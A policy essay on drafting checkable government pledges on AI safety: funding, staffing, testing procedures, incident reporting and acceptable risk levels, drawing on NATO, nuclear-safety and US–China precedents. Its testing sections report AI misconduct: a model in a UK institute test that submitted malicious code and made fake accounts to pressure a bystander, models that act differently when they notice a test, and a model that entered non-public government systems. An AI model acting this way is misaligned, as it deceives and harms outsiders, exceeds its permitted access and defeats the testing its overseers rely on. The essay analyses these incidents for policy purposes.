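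Other states find it much harder to rely on audits of secret spending, and some of the most sensitive AI testing is likely to take place in intelligence agencies. In its 2025 spending review, the UK government announced only a single total for the rise in its intelligence agencies' budget, £600 million in real terms. Reuters found that the October package included an unspecified sum for the National Cyber Security Centre, part of one of those agencies, to expand in Manchester. Britain's national auditor can examine the agencies' accounts, but a foreign government has to trust the auditor's findings. A pledge could therefore exclude secret spending, which would penalise states that test models in secret, or accept a certificate from a national auditor whose independence the other states trust.

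Published figures can be far from the truth when there is no such auditor, as happened during the Cold War. In 1973 the UN General Assembly adopted a Soviet proposal that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by 10%. The five never made the cuts, partly because they had no agreed way to compare or check their budgets. For years the Soviet Union published a defence budget of around 20 billion roubles, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev disclosed that the real figure was 77 billion.

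### Counting people

A pledge of staff is tied more closely to the work than a pledge of money, since an institute can spend a large budget on consultants and office space. Staff are also the scarcest resource in this field, because AI companies want the same people and can usually pay them more. The drafter of a pledge of "thirty specialists" still has to settle several details, starting with whether it means thirty posts or thirty people hired.

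A government can create thirty posts in an afternoon, but filling them may take a year or more. Until then, the institute has vacancies and money it can't spend, which the department may move elsewhere under rules like those at DSIT. Even if nobody is testing the models, the government can claim to have kept both promises because it created the posts and budgeted the funds.

Counting people in post on a fixed date closes that gap. The count should be in full-time equivalents, so that two half-time employees count as one. It should separate technical staff from administrators, and permanent staff from people on loan from companies, who may be very capable but have an employer to go back to.

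A government can meet a staffing target and still leave doubt about how much it has achieved. In 2019 the British government promised 20,000 additional police officers in England and Wales by March 2023, and by then the number of officers had risen by almost 21,000. But forces had lost about that many since 2010, so the total was little higher than it had been then. Some forces also moved officers into desk jobs previously done by civilians, because part of their funding depended on the number of officers. An AI institute with a target for technical staff might similarly assign engineers to work that doesn't need their skills, such as writing press releases.

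A pledge for the AI Security Institute that settles most of these points could read as follows, with invented figures: "In each financial year from April 2027 to March 2030 we will spend at least £100 million, in 2026 prices and excluding gifts, on testing frontier models and researching their risks. Each year we will publish the audited amount and the number of full-time technical staff in post on 31 March." This is longer than most clauses in a summit declaration, but an official from another country could check it in a few hours.

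### NATO's two per cent

NATO's spending pledge is the longest-running one among states that also publish comparable figures. At a summit in Wales in September 2014, a few months after Russia annexed Crimea, members that spent less than 2% of GDP on defence agreed to "aim to move towards" that level within a decade. They also agreed to aim to spend 20% of their defence budgets on major equipment, including related research.

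Three of NATO's 28 members met the 2% guideline in 2014. NATO counted seven of 30 in 2022 and 22 of 32 in 2024. In August 2025, it expected every member except Iceland, which has no armed forces, to reach 2% that year. Several countries, including Belgium and Spain, were expected to reach almost exactly 2.00%, which suggests that they were setting their budgets to just meet the target.

It is hard to give the pledge much credit for the timing, because most of the increase in spending came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and under strong pressure from Washington. But the pledge did provide an agreed figure, so when governments came under pressure to spend more, everyone already knew what counted as enough.

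NATO also had an agreed definition of defence expenditure, whereas there is none for spending on AI safety. NATO's definition covers payments a national government makes specifically to meet the needs of its own armed forces, those of allies or those of the alliance. Military pensions count, as does research that never leads to a usable weapon, but civil defence does not. Police forces and coast guards count only to the extent that they have military training and equipment and could realistically deploy abroad under military command. Because the definition covers payments made during the year, announcing the same money twice does not increase a country's reported spending.

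Governments have still found ways to count more spending under NATO's rules. In 2015 Britain began to include war pensions and some contributions to UN peacekeeping in the defence spending it reports to NATO. The House of Commons Defence Committee concluded the next year that this complied with the rules, but pointed out that Britain had changed what it counted. In 2025 the UK government confirmed that defence spending would reach 2.6% of GDP from 2027. Ministers had earlier explained that the figure was 2.5% without the intelligence services' contribution, which they had newly decided to count.

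Critics of NATO's target of spending 2% of GDP on defence have complained from the start that spending is not the same as capability. Greece has exceeded 2% throughout, but much of its budget goes on personnel and pensions, and its forces have focused mainly on Turkey. Denmark spent well under 2% for years while sending troops to some of the hardest fighting in Afghanistan. A country could reach the target by paying its existing soldiers more, which might help recruitment but would not give the alliance another battalion.

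*The Politics of 2 Percent* (Jan Techau, 2015) is the best-known reply. It accepts that the number is a poor measure of military strength but defends it as a political tool, because it is simple enough for voters and heads of government to argue about. NATO separately assigns each country capability targets, which set out the forces it should provide. These targets are much closer to what the alliance needs, but they are secret and complicated, and few members of parliament could say whether their country meets them. Defence ministries use the percentage to secure their money, and planners then try to make sure the money buys something useful.

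At The Hague in June 2025, NATO members agreed to a new target of 5% of GDP by 2035 and tried to design it to answer the critics. At least 3.5% must be core defence spending under the existing definition and go towards meeting the capability targets. Members must submit annual plans that show a credible path, and they will review the target in 2029. Spain objected that it could provide its assigned forces for 2.1% of GDP. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, doubted this, but Spain was making the same argument as the critics, that an ally should be judged by what it can field.

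The other 1.5% can go to a much looser set of purposes, including infrastructure, cyber security, civil preparedness and the defence industry. This gave governments a reason to relabel other spending, and within weeks Italian politicians were discussing whether a planned €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily could count. But NATO counts this part separately, so spending on a bridge cannot make up for a shortfall in military spending. An AI pledge could likewise set one target for work on AI models and another for wider defences. Based on the 24 October figures, Britain would have reported £120 million under the first and £295 million under the second. A later rise in vaccine spending could not then have hidden a cut to the AI Security Institute.

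## Pledging procedures for testing and reporting

Committing an AI safety institute to testing requires a process pledge, since more funding alone does not oblige it to test anything. The process pledges in the Paris declaration had no deadlines and mostly left open who would act or what would count as having acted.

### The seven parts of a checkable procedure

Outsiders can check a process pledge if its wording settles seven points: the trigger that starts the duty, the actor who must perform it, the act, the standard the act must meet, the deadline, the recipient of the result, and what the public gets to see. A typical vague promise might read, "We will work to ensure that frontier models undergo appropriate testing for biological risks." It names an act and little else. A government could rewrite it like this, with invented figures:

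"Our law will require every developer to notify our AI safety institute 60 days before releasing a frontier model in our country. The institute will test whether the model helps people without biological training to do the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon, using the protocol that the signatories' institutes adopted in March 2027. It will finish within 45 days of the notice and send the full results to the developer and the other institutes. On the day of release, it will publish the model's name, the dates of the test and the overall finding."

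| Part | In the rewritten promise | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer's notice, 60 days before release | The government picks which models to test |
| Actor | The AI safety institute | Each agency leaves the work to another |
| Act | Test whether the model helps untrained people in the laboratory | A meeting with the developer counts as a test |
| Standard | The institutes' common protocol | A written quiz counts as a test |
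| Deadline | 45 days after the notice | The results arrive after the release |
| Recipient | The developer and the other institutes | Nobody who could act on the results sees them |
| Publication | Model's name, dates and overall finding | Outsiders cannot count the tests |

The trigger and the standard need the most care. The pledge has to define "frontier model" precisely, for example as any model on a list that the institute updates every quarter. Otherwise, developers will decide for themselves whether they must give notice. A trigger tied to release also does not cover the months in which a company may use a powerful model internally. A protocol from March 2027 may be out of date a year later, so the pledge could name the body that revises the standard and say how often it must do so.

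### Duty enacted, duty performed, duty performed well

A verifier has to establish whether the state enacted a duty, whether companies performed it, and whether they performed it well. The text of the law is not quite enough to establish the first, because the verifier also needs to know when the duty starts, what exemptions it has, and whether a working office enforces it.

The best evidence that an institute tests every frontier model on sale in its country is a match between its list of tests and a list of those models. Anyone can compile the list of models and make the comparison. Incident reports are harder to check this way because nobody has a complete list of incidents. If a year passes without reports, there may have been no incidents, or companies may not have reported them. The verifier then depends on whistleblowers, journalists and the owners of affected systems, who may know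 of unreported incidents.

Establishing the third fact requires testing the testers themselves. Medical laboratories have long done this through proficiency schemes, in which an outside body sends each laboratory samples whose contents it already knows and compares the answers. Marks and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with AI in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, like many outside evaluators, had no access to the model's weights or training data. An institute could demonstrate its competence by having the other signatories send it a deliberately altered model to examine every year.

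Two American states have passed laws that require AI developers to report safety incidents, and a national government could pledge to enact similar ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), reports that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report an incident, and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

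Anyone can establish the first fact about both laws by reading them. In California, the second is much harder for an outsider to establish, because SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated annual summary. A foreign official may learn from it roughly how many incidents companies reported, but not whether a particular company reported an incident covered in the press.

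How a law defines an incident probably matters more than whether developers have 15 days to report it, as in California, or 72 hours, as in New York. Under California's SB 53, theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm counts if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company whose AI agents broke into another firm's computers might not have to report it to California. New York's definitions largely follow California's, so its shorter deadline mostly brings in the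 same small set of reports sooner.

California's reporting period also starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time to report. A drafter could start the period at the first internal alert instead, and separately require developers to log such alerts.

### Peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety

Governments can rarely repeat each other's tests, but they can question the officials who ran or supervised them. The parties to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety have done this since 1999. The convention covers civil nuclear power plants on land and mostly requires procedures. Each party must have a regulator and a licensing system, assess a plant's safety before construction and throughout its life, and prepare and test emergency plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency acts as secretariat but does not grade the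 parties, and the convention has no penalties.

The review has three steps, which the parties repeat about every three years:

1. **National report.** Each party goes through the convention article by article and explains how it meets each one. It submits this report around seven months before the review meeting.
2. **Written questions.** The other parties read the report and send questions. They exchange several thousand in a typical cycle, and each country answers its own in writing before the meeting.
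3. **Review meeting.** The parties meet in Vienna for two weeks and split into groups of about a dozen, which mix countries with many reactors and countries with few or none. Each country presents its report and takes questions. A rapporteur from elsewhere writes down its good practices and the challenges it still faces, and its next report has to explain what it did about them. At the end the parties agree on a public summary.

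The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its parties to attend review meetings, but only 61 of 72 came in 2011 and 69 of 76 in 2014. A country without reactors has less reason to send its few specialists to Vienna for two weeks. Iran ran a power reactor for more than a decade without joining the convention, and nobody could make it take part. Because of the pandemic, the parties held no review meeting between 2017 and 2023, although the convention allows at most three years between meetings.

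The parties' candor is harder to judge because the convention makes the debates confidential. There is a decent argument for confidentiality, since a regulator may admit to colleagues a weakness that it would hide from the press, but the public cannot tell whether regulators do so. The written record has become more open. The secretariat now publishes each national report unless the country objects, and some countries, including Canada, also publish their answers to the written questions.

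Japan's experience suggests that the questioning was too gentle, at least before 2011. Article 8 of the convention requires an "effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes nuclear energy, but Japan's regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear energy. Japan went through four reviews under this arrangement and changed it only in 2012, after the Fukushima accident and a parliamentary inquiry that blamed collusion between the regulator and the industry. An organisation chart would have been enough to reveal the problem. The other parties had no way to compel a change, and each would soon face questions about its own plants.

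For AI, the most useful features to copy are the article-by-article report and the rule that each report must address the criticisms from the last round. The three-year cycle would be far too slow for a technology whose leading models change within months. AI institutes would also begin with less to report. A nuclear regulator can send inspectors into a plant and withdraw its licence, while an institute that tests models by agreement with the developer may know only what the developer shows it.

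### The US–China incident channel

In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Beijing had not accepted the proposal a day later, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). By the end of that week, the two presidents had met in Washington and agreed to it.

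Each government published its own text. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on the last night of the visit, after *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) had described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. Xinhua published China's list of outcomes, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the next day, with AI as the seventh item.

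*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical American and Chinese passages. In both, the countries establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text schedules the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026", so an October meeting would have satisfied only the American text. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

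The dialogue is a process pledge with a date. The channel is closer to an input pledge, because two staffed offices with a working line between them would be enough to show it had been met. Neither text commits the parties to using the line.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a communication link and a duty to report in separate agreements. Their 1963 memorandum on the Washington–Moscow hotline created a teleprinter link and specified the cable route, the backup radio circuit and the equipment at each end. They did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war. The 1971 agreement specified a trigger, an action and a deadline, and the two states could use a line that operators had been testing every hour for eight years.

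Bessent has since described something closer to a duty. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said in a speech on 10 November that the countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models and had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* adds that either government could quickly warn the other about an incident involving its own models. China's public summary did not include the exchange on testing. A week after the speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents qualified or what should follow an alert. EconoTimes cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure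 for an attack.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition". That report is weak evidence for his exact words, because it credits them to NBC, whereas the White House's *ICYMI* (2026) promotes an interview on Fox News. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) summarises a Reuters report of the Fox interview. In that milder version, both leaders back safety regulations and will work on reasonable rules. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor the incident channel, but says Xi called on the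 two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. Bessent is the only source for this in the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

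| Item | American account | Chinese account | What outsiders could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Next exchange "by November 2026" | Next exchange "in November 2026" | That both governments announced it |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September; alerts about serious incidents, according to Bessent | Agreed in September | That both announced it, but not that a line exists |
| Minimum guardrails | Trump's remarks in an interview, with no definition | Absent from the account of the meeting | Only that Trump made the claim |
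| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's remarks on television | A general call for human control of AI | Only that Bessent made the claim |

The evidence for the first two rows is much stronger than for the last two. Two rival governments published almost the same words about the dialogue and the channel, which is good evidence that they agreed on something. The only evidence for the guardrails is one party's recollection of a conversation, so a drafter should not cite them as a commitment by China. Even the dialogue is hard to follow up, because Xinhua's account of Shenzhen doesn't indicate whether the leaders' talk was the exchange due in November.

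The two governments could make the channel much easier to check without revealing any secrets. They could name the office at each end, announce the date of the first test message, and publish once a year how many alerts each side had sent. A duty to send alerts would require more negotiation, starting with which events would trigger an alert. American officials might want to hear about any Chinese model that gets into outside systems, but the same rule would require them to report their own companies' models, perhaps more often than they expect.

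### When companies keep the procedure and the danger remains

A company can comply with a duty formally without serving its purpose, especially if it writes the standard itself. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but each developer decides most of what its framework requires. In February 2026, *Fortune* reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for systems with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if such a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Whoever is right, OpenAI wrote the disputed wording and could change it. A government that promises to make developers follow their frameworks should therefore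 also specify what a framework must contain.

Honest testers can miss a danger because they run out of time. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* quoted a person who had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as saying that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. By then, the newspaper reported, OpenAI was giving testers of its newer models only a few days. Even the 45 days in the rewritten promise above would have been too short to find those GPT-4 capabilities. The developer loses sales if testing takes longer, so the number of days is likely to be among the most contested terms in any negotiation.

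A test can also fail because the system being tested detects it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the test conditions and turned the pollution controls up. Researchers at West Virginia University found the higher emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to cheat, but an AI model may detect a test without anyone intending it to. Realistic tests reduce that problem, but they also bring the model closer to real people and real computers.

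The UK AI Security Institute ran into this danger in July 2026. During a cyber test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the institute gave the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. There are sensible reasons for both choices, since a model without internet access may not show what it can do, and safeguards can hide its underlying ability. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had no part in the test, to accept it. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

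The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why the model behaved this way. When researchers told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. An evaluator who relied only on questions could have concluded that the model was safe. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so they may have attacked less partly because they thought they were being tested.

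In the replays, telling the model that the target was real made no difference, so an institute cannot rely on instructions to protect outsiders and needs technical barriers. OpenAI has also had trouble with such barriers. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached the records of individual patients.

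Reporting duties written for companies would probably not have covered the July test. Nobody was killed or injured, and the model deceived a stranger rather than its developer, so the incident does not seem to meet SB 53's definition. The institute published its account anyway, about three months after the test. A state that promises to test dangerous models can bind its own testers with a clause like this one, again with invented figures: "Our institute will give a model internet access or remove its safeguards only with the written approval of an official outside the testing team, and a staff member who can halt the model at once will be on duty. If a test affects anyone outside it, the institute will tell them within 24 hours and publish an account within 60 days."

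## Pledging a level of risk

A government can keep a pledge to test every frontier model and still have a dangerous one on the market. If it pledges a level of risk instead, it promises to keep the likelihood of a disaster to that level and chooses its own procedures for doing so. This is the most direct kind of outcome pledge, but it is very hard to check because such disasters are rare.

### Five things to state

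A complete pledge, with invented figures, might read, "In any calendar year, there will be less than a 1% chance that AI models developed or released in our country cause an incident that kills more than 50 people." The sentence specifies the harm (deaths), its severity (more than 50 in one incident), a maximum probability, a period and the models covered.

The period matters because a yearly chance of 1% grows to 63% over a century. Whether the limit applies to each model or to the whole country matters just as much. If fifty models each just met a limit of 0.1% a year and failed independently, the chance that at least one caused a disaster would be nearly 5% a year, almost five times a national limit of 1%.

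The California and New York laws on AI incidents define the harm and its severity but set no maximum probability. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and calls for public deliberation to set them. Aviation has for decades had an acceptable rate of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

A promise of "no loss of control" amounts to a probability of zero, which looks stricter than any percentage, but as with the Call for Control, governments could disagree about whether control had already been lost. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers gave deception and getting around safeguards as examples of evading human oversight, and models have already done both. Limiting the promise to irreversible catastrophe would avoid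 this disagreement, but nobody could then prove a breach in time to act on it. Softer phrases have a similar problem. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, observe that "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon identifies a real concern but is too imprecise to enforce consistently.

Ministers have an understandable reason to avoid numbers, because pledging one means admitting that some risk of mass death is acceptable. Choosing a number is also technically difficult. Safety engineers usually multiply a harm's probability by its severity, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that the severity of human extinction would appear to be infinite, which makes even a negligible probability unacceptable. British safety regulation avoids this difficulty by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them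 until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. That principle doesn't set a level of risk, so a drafter should use it alongside a limit, not in place of one. The IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999) combines the two for radiation, which must stay below prescribed limits and also be as low as reasonably achievable.

### Years without a disaster

A government might offer its clean record as proof that it is keeping the pledge. To see how long the record would have to be, let *p* be the yearly probability of a disaster, and suppose that it is the same every year and that the years are independent. The chance of one quiet year is then 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the risk is below *p*, other states need a record so long that a risk of *p* would produce it only 5% of the time:

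(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is almost exactly −3, and the denominator is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the yearly risk is below 1% therefore takes about 300 years without a disaster. A single disaster during that time would raise this to about 470 years.

| Years without a disaster | Yearly risk that the record rules out with 95% confidence |
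|---|---|
| 1 | Above 95% |
| 3 | Above 63% |
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 30 | Above 9.5% |
| 100 | Above 3% |
| 300 | Above 1% |

A country with a hundred models on its market could not prove its national limit any sooner by counting three years without a disaster as 300 model-years. That count would at best show that each model's risk is below 1% a year, and a hundred independent models with a 1% risk each would together have a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster in any given year.

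Even the claim about each model would fail, because the models are not independent. Developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods, and many products run on the same underlying model. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others. If all hundred models share a weakness that nobody has yet exploited, a year without incidents across all of them is closer to one observation than to a hundred.

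The years also differ because each year's models can do more than the last. That GPT-4o caused no disaster is therefore poor evidence about a newer model that can break into a network by itself. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, although with a smaller computing budget than later models had. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, completed the whole attack in six attempts out of ten.

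### Calculating the risk of a reactor

The nuclear industry has the same problem with rare accidents. In its 1999 principles, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set a target of less than about one case of severe core damage per 10,000 reactor-years for existing plants, and one per 100,000 for future plants. The group also expected that good accident management could make a large release of radioactivity at least ten times less likely than core damage. These expert targets are not binding, because the IAEA's governing board did not adopt the report and it is not an official safety standard.

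By the rule of three, showing from experience that existing plants met the target would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage. Reactors worldwide had accumulated about 8,700 when the report came out, and there had already been several cases of core damage. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl alone put the historical rate at more than twice the target. The advisory group argued that plants had become safer since those accidents. It based this judgement on safety assessments, because there had been too few accidents to show the improvement.

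The assessments break an accident into steps. According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to do this on a large scale. In an invented example, a plant loses outside power once in ten years, its emergency generators then fail one time in a hundred, and the last cooling system also fails one time in a hundred. Multiplying the three figures gives one meltdown in 100,000 years from this sequence. Engineers repeat the calculation for every sequence they can think of and add up the results.

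Multiplying the figures is correct only if each one accounts for the earlier failures. At Fukushima in 2011, the same tsunami disabled most of the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down. A risk estimate that treated those failures as independent would have been far too low.

Reactors suit this method despite such mistakes. Pumps and valves have long failure records, a plant's design changes slowly, and physics limits the ways a core can melt. Inspectors can also enter the plant and check whether the equipment matches the model. According to Jackson and colleagues, frontier AI lacks the most important of these conditions, because nobody can list in advance the ways a general-purpose system might fail. People who misuse AI also look for weaknesses and change their methods when one fails.

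### A modelled estimate for AI

A government that pledges a level of AI risk will still have to rely on a calculation, and should publish the reasoning behind it as a safety case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. For the 1% pledge above, the government would have to argue that it had considered nearly all the ways a model could kill more than 50 people, that their estimated probabilities add up to less than 1%, and that the safeguards work as well as the estimates assume. It would also have to explain how it would notice if any of this stopped being true. Other states could then challenge the weakest step in the argument before a disaster happens.

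Jackson and colleagues regard safety cases and numerical risk models as complementary. A safety case does not itself produce a probability and may omit some dangers. A risk model provides numbers but no argument that a government should rely on them.

Work on quantifying AI risk has advanced furthest for cyber attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a method in which researchers describe an attack step by step and estimate how often people attempt it, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. They first make these estimates for a world without AI, then adjust them for a model's abilities using test scores and expert judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to a set of cyber scenarios. Language models simulating experts supplied some of the estimates. Of the nine scenarios that Anterola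 and colleagues compare, only one has estimates of AI's effect from human experts.

Anterola and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to ask how much extra damage a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. They calculate that safeguards would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would allow in order to keep the model's expected addition below $1 billion a year. This implies that a public release would add about $67 billion a year.

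The $67 billion is an illustration, not a forecast, since the researchers chose many of the inputs by their own judgement. The starting estimate alone has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would put the extra damage anywhere from about $13 billion to $133 billion. On their other assumptions, a public release would therefore clearly break a $1 billion limit, but with a $50 billion limit nobody could tell whether the government had kept its pledge. A drafter can avoid this problem by requiring the upper end of the range to stay below the limit, which would also give governments a reason to pay for research that narrows the range.

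The same researchers found too little evidence to set any numerical limit for biological weapons. The cyber figures have a further weakness, similar to the one at Fukushima. A risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might rise and fall together, and Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume they do not. An AI model that is unusually good at finding a way into a network is probably also good at moving around inside it, so treating the two abilities as unrelated can understate the chance of a complete attack.

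For now, a government could defend a rough estimate of some cyber risks, but an estimate of the risk from biological weapons or loss of control would mostly reflect its experts' opinions. Those opinions are still worth publishing if the experts explain their reasons, but a pledge should not present them as measurements.

### What happened to the Seoul thresholds

In the Seoul statement of May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union said they planned to identify shared thresholds at which AI risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" in time for the AI Action Summit in France in February 2025. China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex (2024).

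The statement contained a process pledge to work towards an outcome pledge. It was worded as a plan with an ambition rather than a promise to deliver, although the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that the countries had "signed up to developing proposals". The statement did not name an office to write the proposals. It identified two abilities that could pose severe risks, helping non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight, but did not specify what level of either would be unacceptable.

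Sixteen companies had gone further the day before in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish safety frameworks before the French summit, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is close to an outcome pledge, except that each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them if it explains why.

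Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 count by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, of twelve published company policies, including some from companies outside the original sixteen. Nine contained capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting deployment. But the thresholds were hard to compare. For cyber attacks, Google DeepMind's depends on the additional harm expected, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Anthropic had put off setting a cyber threshold, and its February 2026 framework dropped the category. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also found that companies published very little about how they had determined the probability and severity of the harms they tracked.

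No government has stated how much risk from AI is acceptable. The OECD consulted the public about risk thresholds in 2024, but the French summit closed with a statement that set none, and the United States and Britain did not sign it. The European Union, which had joined the Seoul statement, later issued a code of practice that calls on developers to estimate and model serious risks with "state of the art" methods, but as Jackson and colleagues note, the code does not define those methods.

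Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that at the UN Security Council in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for common standards for assessing risks, and Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents. Seven weeks later, Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, all parties to the Seoul statement, signed the Paris declaration and promised to establish a common framework for managing risk. Government.nl's copy of the declaration says the companies' Seoul commitments helped lay the groundwork but doesn't mention the ministers' own statement. Two and a half years after Seoul, governments had promised further work but had not agreed on a shared level of risk.

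Governments had a partial excuse, since nobody could have calculated a reliable limit for biological risk by February 2025. But they could have published their disagreements. A better clause would have required named institutes to each estimate the same risk separately, such as the yearly damage from AI-assisted cyber attacks, and to publish their figures and assumptions by a fixed date. Even widely different estimates would have shown ministers what they still had to settle.

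### Foreign models, luck and silence

If a disaster happens, governments may disagree about whose pledge it breaks. A criminal in one country might use a model from a second, running on computers in a third, to attack a hospital in a fourth. The 1% pledge above makes the countries where the model was developed and released responsible, but not the country that hosts the computers. The hospital's government isn't responsible either if it never allowed the model onto its market.

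Investigators would still have to show that AI contributed to the attack. Jackson and colleagues note that databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's role in an attack, even when other sources confirm it. It is also becoming harder to compare attacks with what would have happened without AI, because ordinary criminals now use AI for routine work. One answer is to copy aviation, where the country in which an aircraft crashes leads the investigation and the countries that registered, designed and built it can take part. Each country has an interest in blaming someone else, but each can see the evidence against itself. A modelled estimate avoids part of the problem because it covers what a model is likely to cause, so nobody has to trace a particular attack.

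Luck also makes results a poor guide to a government's conduct. A careless state with a yearly risk of 5%, five times the limit, has a 60% chance of getting through a decade without a disaster. A careful state that keeps its risk just under 1% still has almost a 10% chance of suffering one in that time. Punishing states only for disasters would leave most careless ones unpunished and occasionally penalise a careful one. Other states should judge the safety case each year and, after a disaster, check whether the case had covered that kind of accident and whether the safeguards it described were in place.

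Near misses provide more evidence because they are more common. A government might therefore prefer to promise "fewer than ten serious AI incidents a year", because anyone could count the incidents. But it could keep that promise by discouraging reports, and a company would improve the national record if it looked less hard for intrusions. The figures are unreliable even without such a target, since participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper were concerned that developers highlight successes rather than failures.

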